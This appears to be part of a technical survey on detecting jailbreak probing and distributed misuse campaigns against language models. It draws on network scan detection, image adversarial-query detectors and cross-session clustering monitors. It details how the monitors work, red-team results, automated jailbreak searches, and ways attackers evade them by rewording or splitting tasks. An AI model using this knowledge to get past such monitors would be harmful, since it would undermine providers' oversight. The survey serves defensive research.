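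A tester whom the detector clears may still be flagged later. In the version of TRW built into Bro, each verdict expires after an hour and counting starts again. If the tester's verdicts expire in the same way, the chance of at least one alarm reaches 97% after five verdicts. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) reported something similar on a university network in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. About a third of the addresses that TRW had listed as scanners also appeared on its list of benign sources, and many had switched back and forth several times.

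The 80% and 20% figures come from network traffic, but a safeguard blocks ordinary AI users much less often than ordinary network connections fail. If benign users get through 99% of the time and probers 20%, each block multiplies Λ by 80 and each answer divides it by about 5. Two blocks in a row then raise an alarm, and the tester's chance of triggering one rises to about 85%. An honest user who rephrases a question after a mistaken block could easily trigger one. TRW avoids this problem on networks by ignoring repeat visits to the same address. To do the same, an AI service would have to recognise when two differently worded requests are for the same thing.

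Testers are not the only users with good reasons to fail often. Moderators paste threats and abuse into a model for classification, toxicologists ask about poisons, crime writers ask about murder, and safety researchers provoke refusals deliberately. Automated jobs probably also cause repeated failures, since a script may send the same blocked request all night. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) checked legitimate clients that had failed to log in more than 20 times before succeeding. All appeared to be automated jobs set up with the wrong password. An application that sends all its customers' requests through one developer account resembles the proxies that caused most of TRW's false alarms at LBL.

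For crawlers and proxies, Jung and colleagues suggest demanding more evidence before blocking a source, or lifting blocks automatically after a time. A provider could do the same for shared accounts. For a verified tester, a separate *θ*₀ that matches the tester's normal block rate would be better. If that rate is close to a real attacker's, the operator cannot tell the two apart by counting failures and needs other evidence, such as who the customer is and what the requests are for.

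### When the service causes the failure

TRW assumes that a connection attempt fails because the visitor doesn't know which services the network offers. Alsaleh and van Oorschot tested this assumption on a network where people switched their laptops off and opened and closed programs all day. With settings close to the defaults, TRW flagged 5,071 sources over two weeks. At least 2,383 of them (47%) were benign and had tried to reach services that were available at some point in those two weeks, but not when they tried. Because roughly 479,000 sources attempted a connection, the false-positive rate was still only about 0.5%.

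Changing the settings did not solve the problem. Raising *α* to 10% tripled the number of flagged sources, but 39% of them were still benign. Keeping a record of past connections for a full day reduced the benign share to 19%, but TRW then flagged only 57 sources.

The researchers' revision, called Stateful TRW, keeps a list of services that have recently responded to someone. A failed attempt at a listed service no longer counts, while one at anything else still multiplies Λ. With a three-day memory, the revision removed 35% of the false positives on average across ten combinations of settings. With a one-week memory and three days to fill the list before counting began, it removed 77%. At a second university, where users had less freedom to install software, Alsaleh and van Oorschot report a reduction of 29%, or 94% under a broader definition of false positives.

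The labels somewhat favour the revision, because the researchers also used a list of available services to identify benign sources. The idea still seems useful for AI. When a provider updates a refusal classifier, requests that worked last week may fail, and regular customers will collect blocks without having changed their behaviour. A detector could ignore blocks on kinds of request that the safeguard allowed until recently, or at least give them less weight. However, it would then be worse at detecting adversaries who probe areas where the provider tightened the rules on purpose.

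### Attempts spread over many sources

Jung and colleagues treated each address as a separate actor and explicitly left out scans shared among several machines. Sharing the work this way was already common in password guessing against SSH, a standard protocol for remote login. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts from 138 addresses in 32 hours. Each address averaged fewer than two attempts, too few for any test of single sources. Yet the machines were almost perfectly synchronised and together tried usernames in alphabetical order.

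SPICE, a detector by Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, tried to find such groups by looking for unusual traffic. It scores each packet (a small unit of network data) by how improbable its combination of addresses and ports is, and keeps the more unusual packets longer so it can connect events days or weeks apart. It then groups related packets using simulated annealing, a search procedure that repeatedly rearranges the groups to find a better fit. The designers expected SPICE to find every scan that existing tools caught and many slower ones, with "manageable false positives". Jung and colleagues note that it needs far more computation than TRW. Gates reports in *Coordinated Scan Detection* (2009) that its groups also included misconfigured machines and attempts to overload a server.

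Gates started from what the attacker wants to learn. Someone who divides a scan among several machines wants them to cover the network without wasting effort on the same addresses twice. The detector therefore looks for a set of scans that together cover a large continuous part of the network with little overlap. If two scans target the address sets *A*₀ and *A*₁, their overlap is

|*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁| / |*A*₀ ∪ *A*₁|,

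the number of shared addresses divided by the number that either scan targeted. The algorithm builds a group by adding scans and removing the most redundant ones. Of 21 types of attacker that Gates distinguishes by their pattern of targets, it covers the nine that scan a large enough continuous block. The target that Gates set was to detect at least 98% of these coordinated scans with under 1% false positives on networks of about 65,000 addresses. In controlled tests with existing scanning tools, Gates judged the false-positive rate acceptably low.

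The method needs another detector to find the individual scans first, so it cannot find a group whose members each stay below that detector's threshold. It would also be hard to apply directly to language models, because coverage is easy to measure over a network's fixed list of addresses, but there is no complete list of possible requests. Low overlap may also be the wrong sign to look for, since the three accounts asking about *Harbour* revealed their connection by reusing one another's phrases.

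In *Exposure Maps* (2006), Whyte, van Oorschot and Kranakis proposed looking at what visitors scan for instead of who is scanning. Defenders then don't have to attribute every attempt to a source, which may be impossible when the attacker controls other people's machines.

### Counting failures across a whole site

Javed and Paxson also began without trying to identify the attacker. They counted all failed password logins at LBL and looked for periods when the total was too high. Their records covered eight years and 2,243 servers. They first removed the easy cases, which were clients that failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour and never succeeded.

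The researchers then divided the remaining logins into batches of 100 and counted the failures in each. Legitimate users failed about 7 times per batch, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every login had failed independently with a 7% chance, the standard deviation would be 2.55. Real failures vary more because some users are more forgetful than others, and someone who has forgotten a password is more likely to fail again than someone who has just mistyped it. To model this extra spread, they used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance of failure vary.

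To detect a lasting increase, they used a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If *Y*ₙ is the number of failures in batch *n* and *μ* is the normal average, the running total is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *Y*ₙ − *μ* − *k*),

and the alarm sounds when *S*ₙ exceeds a threshold *H*. The allowance *k* prevents small fluctuations from adding up. Javed and Paxson wanted to detect ten extra failures per batch and set *k* = 5 and *H* = 20. Under attack, a typical batch then has 17 failures and adds 17 − 7 − 5 = 5 to the total, which passes 20 at the fifth batch. In normal times a typical batch subtracts 5, and the total stays near zero.

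The model predicted one false alarm per 3,720 batches. The site produced about five batches a day, so that is one false alarm roughly every two years, or about four over the whole period. Javed and Paxson instead give two a year, or 16 in total. When they ran the detector on data with suspected attackers removed, it raised 12 false alarms. The model therefore seems to have underestimated false alarms by a factor of three relative to the corrected prediction of four, perhaps because it treats batches as independent while real login trouble can last for days. An operator who uses such a model to set an alarm should check the alarm against data from real quiet periods.

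This kind of alarm shows when something happened but not who did it. The researchers discarded the alarm periods that a single source could explain, about three quarters of the total. From the rest, they excluded users who had previously logged in from the same machine, including those who had mistyped their username by one character. They then looked by hand for groups of machines that had tried the same servers or usernames.

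This left 99 attack periods, of which nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines, and only 37 benign machines ended up among the suspects. Two campaigns had broken in, one apparently without the laboratory noticing. In one of the quietest campaigns, 1,734 machines each made between five and six attempts an hour. A detector that watched each source's activity across the whole site could have caught many of the other campaigns, but at least three were too quiet for it. Nobody knows how many campaigns the method missed, so its detection rate is unknown. By design, it would probably miss an attacker who made no more than about 45 guesses a day.

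Password guessing has since reached a far larger scale. *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale* (2020) describes a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, that imitated about 65,000 machines. In 1,000 days it recorded 11 billion attack attempts from 4.5 million addresses, an average of roughly 2,400 per address. The data are useful for studying attackers but can't be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate, because a honeypot has no innocent users to flag. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* (2019), Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr proposed linking distributed sources by the software they use, since an attacker will probably run the same program on every machine. Similar clues might help link AI accounts.

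An AI provider could easily count blocks across its whole service, but the more traffic the service has, the harder it is to detect a campaign this way. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and blocks 38,000 of them, or 0.38%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. A month-long campaign the size of AISI's search of Anthropic's system, at 22,000 attempts a day, could raise the total by more than half if most attempts failed. At a billion requests a day, the service would block 3.8 million, and the same campaign would raise that number by at most 0.6%, which normal variation would probably hide. Keeping a separate count for each policy category would make the campaign easier to detect, especially in a category such as biological weapons, where ordinary users rarely trigger a block.

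## Spotting queries that are nearly the same

A campaign too small to change a service's total number of blocks may still stand out because its requests resemble one another. Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers, where attackers look for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them but a person still sees the same picture.

### Why a boundary search repeats itself

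If a classifier returns only a label, one query shows which side of the decision boundary an image is on, but not how far away the boundary is or in which direction. To find out, the attacker has to submit similar images and see which ones change the label. Very different images would reveal little, because the boundary near them may have a different shape. The search also stays in one small area because the finished adversarial example must look like the original.

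In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured how small that area is. In eight kinds of search, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images. A successful search usually took thousands of queries, so a defender who compares queries has many chances to notice the search.

### One account's nearest neighbours

The detector of Chen and colleagues keeps a history for each account. Comparing raw pixels would not work well, because shifting or brightening a picture changes most of its pixel values. A neural network called an encoder, *E*, therefore turns each image into 256 numbers, and the researchers trained it to give similar-looking images similar numbers. The training minimises

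*L* = ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ₚ‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*ⱼ − *e*ₙ‖²),

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, and *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ are those of two different images. The first term pulls the matching pair together. The second pushes the other pair apart until the distance between them reaches the margin *m*.

When a new query *x* arrives, the detector finds the *k* most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances:

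*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ⱼ)‖.

If *d*(*x*) falls below a threshold *τ*, the detector flags the query, and the operator can clear the history and ban the account. Chen and colleagues chose the *τ* that gives their 0.1% false-positive rate when one user submits all the training images in random order. They chose *k* = 50. A larger *k* allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levelled off at about 50. A larger *k* also delays detection, because the detector cannot flag anything until the history holds *k* queries.

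The researchers let an attacker continue from a new account after each ban and counted the detections. One kind of search took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and a slower kind took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both work out at one detection per 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a test that needs 50 earlier queries. Every search eventually succeeded, but the defence forced the attacker to use hundreds or thousands of accounts for each adversarial example. Among the searches the researchers disguised, the most successful still triggered 97 detections on average.

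An immediate ban shows the attacker which query triggered detection. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. If no user sends more than 2²⁰ queries, a ban can come at only 21 points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. However, the delay may give an attacker up to twice as many queries from each account.

Storage is cheap because the detector keeps encodings instead of images. For a user who sends 1,800 images a minute without pause, 100 hours of history takes up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices.

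The detector protects only against attackers who submit variations of a particular image. The classifier in the experiment was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after trying about 13 dissimilar pictures.

### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Having to open a new account every 51 queries does little to stop an attacker when accounts are cheap. Li, Shan and colleagues describe a run in which an attacker who kept changing accounts got answers to 322 of 328 queries and completed the search. Putting everyone's queries into one history would solve this, but Chen's detector would then have to compare each new image with every stored query. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds per image, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier itself.

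Blacklight makes a shared history practical by replacing distances with exact matches between short codes:

1. It adds a secret random number to each pixel value and rounds the result to coarse steps of 50, so most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and slides a window along them, usually 20 values wide. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
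3. It applies a one-way hash to each window. Identical windows give identical codes, while windows that differ at all give unrelated ones, and nobody can work backwards from the code.
4. It keeps the 50 highest codes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It looks up those codes in a table of all recent fingerprints, whoever sent them, and rejects the query if more than 25 match a single earlier image.

Near-duplicates match because each value belongs to at most 20 windows, so changing one value enough to survive the rounding leaves more than 99% of the windows unchanged. Lookup time barely grows with the number of stored images. With a million stored, Blacklight added 4 to 8 milliseconds per small image and needed about 2 gigabytes.

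Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight kinds of search against four classifiers, and Blacklight detected every one. It needed an average of two to eight queries to detect seven of the searches and 18 to 42 to detect the eighth. When Blacklight rejected each flagged query, no search succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

It flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign queries in the standard tests. The rate was 0.37% for Flickr photographs that shared a keyword, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The rate was 1.74% for frames from YouTube videos. Such rates are easier to accept because a user who triggers a false alarm has one image rejected rather than losing their account.

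These figures exclude exact copies, which the researchers removed first. The Flickr collections contained about 1,036 copies per 80,000 images, so counting them as false alarms would raise the rate from 0.37% to roughly 1.7%. An operator can safely exempt exact copies if the classifier is deterministic, since an attacker then learns nothing new by repeating a query.

Adaptive attacks published in 2023 defeated both detectors, along with others of the same type.

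### The price of looser matching

Flagging queries that are less alike is an obvious fix, but it can increase false positives. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered the number of matching codes Blacklight required from 25 to 15, the false-positive rate on one set of small images rose from about zero to 0.74%. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a general limit on what such a detector can achieve.

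Their detector turns images into features with a function *H* and reports a match when two sets of features are within a distance *τ*. The function may stretch or shrink distances, but only within fixed limits:

*K*_L ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*_U ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

Let *M* be the average distance between two benign images and *α* the chance that two benign images match. An attack query differs from an earlier one by a random change *δ* whose typical size per pixel value is *β*. The limit follows in three steps:

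1. An attack query can match only if ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *τ*/*K*_L.
2. Two benign images always match if they are within *τ*/*K*_U of each other. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, at most a share *M K*_U/*τ* of benign pairs are further apart. Hence 1 − *α* ≤ *M K*_U/*τ*, or *τ* ≤ *M K*_U/(1 − *α*).
3. Putting the two together gives

detection rate ≤ P( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K*_U/*K*_L) · *M*/(1 − *α*) ).

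Detection is therefore hardest when attack queries are widely spread (a large *β*) and benign queries are close together (a small *M*). Tolerating more false positives raises the limit.

However, the formula is too loose for choosing a threshold. Raising *α* from 0.1% to 1% changes 1/(1 − *α*) only from 1.001 to 1.010, so the limit hardly moves in the range operators care about. Measured curves are more useful. In experiments with the fingerprints of Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, Hooda and colleagues found that a higher detection rate always came with more false positives.

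*α* is a rate per pair of images, but the detector compares each new query with every image in its history. If these comparisons were independent, a false match in one of every billion pairs would cause a detector with a million stored images to flag about 0.1% of benign queries.

Spreading the queries out makes the attack harder to detect but also slows it down. Hooda and colleagues show that answers from more distant images give the attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move in.

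### Looking beyond single pairs

Later defences look for patterns across many queries, which comparing two images cannot reveal. *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum. An attacker's search gradually builds a large connected group, while most benign queries remain alone or in small groups. Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. If an attacker keeps each pair fairly dissimilar, the average similarity stays low, but the sum still grows as the search continues.

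A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network then examines the shape of any group with more than 15 queries. Without the neural network, the false-positive rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.29%.

The complete system flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of benign ones, and needed about 20 queries to detect a search. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. The worst results, 18% and 20%, came on small images, where some searches finished within ten queries and gave the detector too little data.

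The same tests show how much a detection rate depends on the attack an evaluator chooses. Blacklight's developers reported that it flagged 95.1% of the queries in one kind of search on large photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a different version of that search and measured a detection rate of 3%.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. If *δ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁ is the change from one image to the next, they compute the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

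*DS* = (*δ*ᵢ₋₁ · *δ*ᵢ) / (‖*δ*ᵢ₋₁‖ ‖*δ*ᵢ‖).

Suppose each query is the same picture plus fresh random noise *u*. Then *δ*ᵢ₋₁ = *u*ᵢ₋₁ − *u*ᵢ₋₂ and *δ*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁, which share the term *u*ᵢ₋₁ with opposite signs. With thousands of pixel values, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular and equally long, so the cosine between the two differences is consistently close to −1/2. Cosines from benign images vary widely. A small neural network uses a histogram of the last 256 cosines to detect whether a search is under way.

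This detector caught more than 99.4% of attack queries, and adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 5% of the time. It also raised fewer false alarms than fingerprints did, although successive film frames still caused many:

| Benign images | Blacklight | PIHA | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed photographs (ImageNet) | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
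| Night-time aerial images | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The method depends on the order of queries, so a busy service would have to separate the traffic first. With ten benign queries for every attack query, the detector caught almost nothing. Park and colleagues then added a filter that forwards only queries that resemble recent ones, and detection rose above 99%.

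Frames from a security camera look alike for innocent reasons, and Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to distinguish them from attacks by the classifier's answers. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the probabilities the classifier assigns form a pattern over time, much as the scores in the *Harbour* log fell step by step. The researchers expect no such pattern from a camera, though one that follows a slowly moving object might produce it. Their system detected every attack sequence with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing detector. These rates are for sequences of queries, so they cannot be compared with Blacklight's rates for single images.

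*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) retested the detectors of Li, Zhang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues, along with AdvQDet, and found all three still vulnerable to attack. Adding input randomisation, in which the service randomly crops and resizes each image before classifying it, reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

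Randomisation probably helps because two similar images may get different labels by chance. The attacker learns less from each answer and needs more queries, which gives the detector more to find. The figure is the best case. Randomisation also usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate for other users.

Ali and colleagues also recommend that evaluators always measure false positives, which AdvQDet's developers had not reported, and repeat attacks from new starting points. Repeating attacks matters because no detector can store queries forever. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues' system clears its history every 24 hours.

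### What changes with text

Li, Shan and colleagues tried Blacklight on a film review classifier, taking fingerprints from windows over the numbers that represent the words. Blacklight detected three kinds of search at the second query and wrongly flagged 0.49% of benign reviews. Fingerprints can therefore work on text when a search keeps most of the wording.

An adversarial image has to look like the original, but someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model can use any wording that obtains it. In the *Harbour* log, account C asked "Who speaks last in *Harbour*?" and account A then asked "Which character speaks last in *Harbour*?" Both contain the phrase "speaks last in *Harbour*", which a fingerprint could catch. Account B's next question, "Which character has the last line in *Harbour*?", uses five of the six words in A's question but shares no run of three words with it.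 The first and last questions in the log share only the word "the".

An encoder that compares meaning could connect all nine questions, and Chen and colleagues suggested building suitable encoders for other kinds of data. But benign users' questions often share a meaning too, like those from the students with the same homework deadline, and an application may put the same instructions before every customer's question. In Hooda's terms, text can both increase *β* and reduce *M*. Rewording may also take the sender little effort, whereas an image attacker who spreads queries out gets worse information.

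An image service can ignore exact copies of a query, but the operator of a language model should count them, because the model's refusals are partly random. According to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), researchers are only beginning to consider using query history to defend language models.

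## Grouping related requests from many users

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues set three requirements for a defence that groups requests by meaning: it must gather an attacker's attempts into the same group, judge correctly whether a group is an attack, and spare ordinary users. Most image detectors had no separate step for judging a group. They treated close similarity as enough evidence of an attack, which is why frames from a single film caused so many false alarms.

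### Embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder in Chen's image detector did the same for pictures. If the defender scales every embedding to length 1, the similarity of two texts with embeddings *a* and *b* is

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *b*ᵢ,

the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls as the texts have less in common. A cluster is a group of texts with similar embeddings, and its centroid is the average of those embeddings.

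Comparing all stored conversations with one another is a thorough way to find clusters, but a live service cannot repeat that for every new request. Suppose the service has stored *N* = 1,000,000 conversations in *M* = 10,000 clusters, with *d* = 1,000 numbers per embedding. The work for one new request is roughly as follows.

| Method | Growth of the work | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster everything again | *dN*² | 1,000 trillion |
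| Compare the request with every stored conversation | *dN* | 1 billion |
| Compare the request with every centroid | *dM* | 10 million |

Brown and colleagues used centroids in their 2026 monitor of agent traffic, which they designed to catch attackers who split a hacking task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught about 20% of these campaigns, although it caught nearly every attack that split a task within a single conversation.

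### How the online monitor works

The monitor handles each request in six steps:

1. **Score.** A per-request monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the same text into a vector *e*.
3. **Assign.** The system finds the centroid *c*ⱼ with the highest similarity ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If that similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one, and the centroid shifts slightly towards it.
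4. **Store.** The cluster keeps a buffer of suspicious members with their scores, sorted from most to least suspicious and without duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** The request goes to a second model if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions.
6. **Judge.** The second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious stored members and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

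For the cluster's evidence, the monitor adds up the *k* highest stored scores, *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍ₖ₎, and requires

*s*₍₁₎ + … + *s*₍ₖ₎ > *H* and *s*₍ₖ₎ > *h*.

The first condition lets several moderate scores together trigger a review, and the second prevents one or two very high scores from triggering one on their own. Brown and colleagues set the thresholds using data they had kept out of the final tests.

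In the *Harbour* log, suppose *k* = 4, *H* = 3.5 and *h* = 0.5, and the questions fall into one cluster. When account B asks who speaks in the last chapter, the cluster already holds four questions with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88. These add up to 3.71, so the second model reviews the group at this fifth question. The refusal classifier blocks all nine questions in the log anyway, so the review would matter most for a tenth question that scored 0.48. The classifier would allow that question, but the second model would read it alongside the earlier ones and could refuse it.

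Gathering might already fail at the ninth question, "Which character has the last line?" The question does not name the novel, so its embedding could be closer to other people's questions about plays and films than to the other questions about the novel.

The buffer comes from the per-account defence that Brown and colleagues published in 2025. The buffer kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones, so a long run of harmless requests could not displace them. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen benign one. The buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large judging model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Brown and colleagues assumed the provider could trace every request to one user, but the 2026 monitor does not rely on that assumption.

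Showing the second model only the most suspicious members also helps it judge, because adding context without selecting it can make a judge worse. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compares a judge that reads sessions one at a time with a judge that reads the whole log at once. In 12 of 26 attack scenarios, no single session was enough to reveal the attack. In six others, the single-session judge raised a flag but the whole-log judge did not, because routine work dominated the log.

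The second model in Brown's monitor has instructions to give more weight to evidence from separate sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities, security competitions or software repairs. Only escalated requests wait for the second model, so about 99% of requests took little longer than with the per-request monitor alone.

### Catching tasks divided among accounts

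Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 hacking exercises. An automated attacker split each exercise among several agents, and the researchers scattered the agents' conversations at random through recorded traffic from coding and web agents. They repeated the test five times with new benign samples. They also tested a per-request monitor with the same language model and safety prompt, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of grouping.

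| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-request | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-request | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-request | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Grouping caught more campaigns at a similar false-positive rate. To catch 85% of campaigns in the larger stream, the per-request monitor had to refuse about twice as many benign conversations.

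These figures do not clearly support Brown and colleagues' claim that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The gap is between 6 and 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one. The fall from over 81% to 65.8% could be due to the larger test's stricter false-positive rate, its additional benign traffic, or both.

Grouping also caught campaigns sooner. In the larger stream, at the setting that caught 85% of campaigns, the 99th percentile of the delay before the first refusal was 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for a per-request monitor that caught 68.3%. This measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them.

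Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would be hard to accept in practice. One stream held 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 benign conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. On a real service, attackers probably account for far fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The benign traffic was mostly ordinary software work, and the test policy treated hacking exercises as forbidden, so a service with many professional security testers would probably refuse more legitimate requests.

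### Traces left by repeated jailbreaks

Over two months, six people attacked successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked and could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

During the exercise, parts of a campaign sometimes fell into neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single one. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms about ordinary users, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the highest-scoring members.

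The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the red team tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 sessions that divided a task within one conversation. Because the team helped improve the monitor throughout, these counts don't show how often a determined attacker would beat the final version.

The monitor also caught jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, even when the attacker had not divided the task. People who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse variations of it, and they kept doing so after switching user names, so the second model received several versions together.

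Brown and colleagues checked whether this evidence came from other sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. The increase across sessions is encouraging for detecting probing, because an attacker's failed versions become evidence against the next one. However, six people working on the same set of exercises for two months may repeat themselves more than unrelated attackers would.

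### Stopping automated searches

Sabolić and colleagues tested the same idea against automated searches with one-bit feedback. They built their own version of Brown's monitor, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. Once a cluster contains five different requests, a second model checks up to eight of them, starting with any that the per-request classifier blocked. If it classifies the cluster as harmful, the defence blocks every later request that joins it, whereas Brown's monitor applies its decision only to the current request.

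A cluster that passes its first review gets another when it reaches max(*n* + 5, 2*n* + 1) members, where *n* was its size at the last review. Reviews come at 5, 11, 23, 47 members and so on, so a cluster that grows to 1,000 members is reviewed only eight times. This keeps down the cost of running the second model, but a bad cluster that passes one review can more than double in size before the next.

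The researchers ran two searches on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They counted a search as successful if the defence allowed the complete harmful request, whether or not a model would have answered it.

| Search, without changes | Attempts allowed per harmful request | Success against the per-request classifier | Success against the grouping defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's boundary search | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
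| PAIR, an older automated search | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

Both searches send many similar attempts, which soon share a cluster. In a further test on ten easier requests, the second model flagged every cluster from AISI's search within that cluster's first five attempts. Once a cluster is flagged, every response is a block, so the attacker learns nothing from further attempts in it.

The 9% figure depends on how well the search is tuned. A better-tuned version of PAIR succeeded about 26% of the time, and 49% with ten times as many attempts. The researchers then improved the instructions for the per-request classifier, which reduced this version's success rate to 0% on 15 requests without blocking more benign traffic.

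Searches adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

A provider should therefore not assume that grouping will stop an attacker who expects it. Grouping still helps against existing tools, which would otherwise work without modification.

Along with this improvement, the grouping defence blocked ten times as many benign requests, 3.5% compared with 0.35% for the per-request classifier. On a service with ten million benign requests a day, that is 350,000 mistaken blocks instead of 35,000. One likely reason is that a wrong verdict on a cluster affects everyone who later asks about the same subject.

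The researchers call their false-positive rates a lower bound because they removed anything not clearly harmless from the benign traffic, including mild profanity and role-play prompts. In a separate test, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the traffic deliberately raised the false-positive rate by about five percentage points. A team that deploys such a defence should monitor which topics it blocks as well as how many requests.

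A low similarity threshold merges unrelated benign requests into large clusters, some of which the second model wrongly flags. A high threshold leaves an attack's requests scattered across many small clusters. The minimum cluster size for review had less effect on ordinary users. Raising it from 2 to 20 greatly reduced calls to the second model, while the false-positive rate stayed about the same.

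These results come from the researchers' own implementation, which used general-purpose language models with written instructions. A provider could train classifiers for the task, which might perform better. The defence also had no account data, whereas a real provider might know that two accounts share a payment card. Only one of the 35 harmful requests fell in the chemical and biological category, and it concerned an illegal drug, not a weapon. The study therefore provides little evidence about the misuse that providers guard against most strictly.

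### Clustering after the fact

Some campaigns last long enough for a provider to find them without checking every request live. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic uses to analyse large batches of past conversations. A language model first extracts facets of each conversation, such as its topic and the user's task. The system then embeds one of these short descriptions instead of the raw text, so padding and wording affect the grouping less.

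Clio forms clusters with *k*-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. A model titles and summarises each cluster, and further rounds of grouping arrange the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

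The system has found coordinated accounts that each looked innocent. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple text matching would have missed several of the campaigns they found.

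Clusters can also help a provider avoid blocking ordinary users by mistake. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged but the model had rated as low concern. They found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. An operator could run the same check on clusters of requests that a live monitor has blocked.

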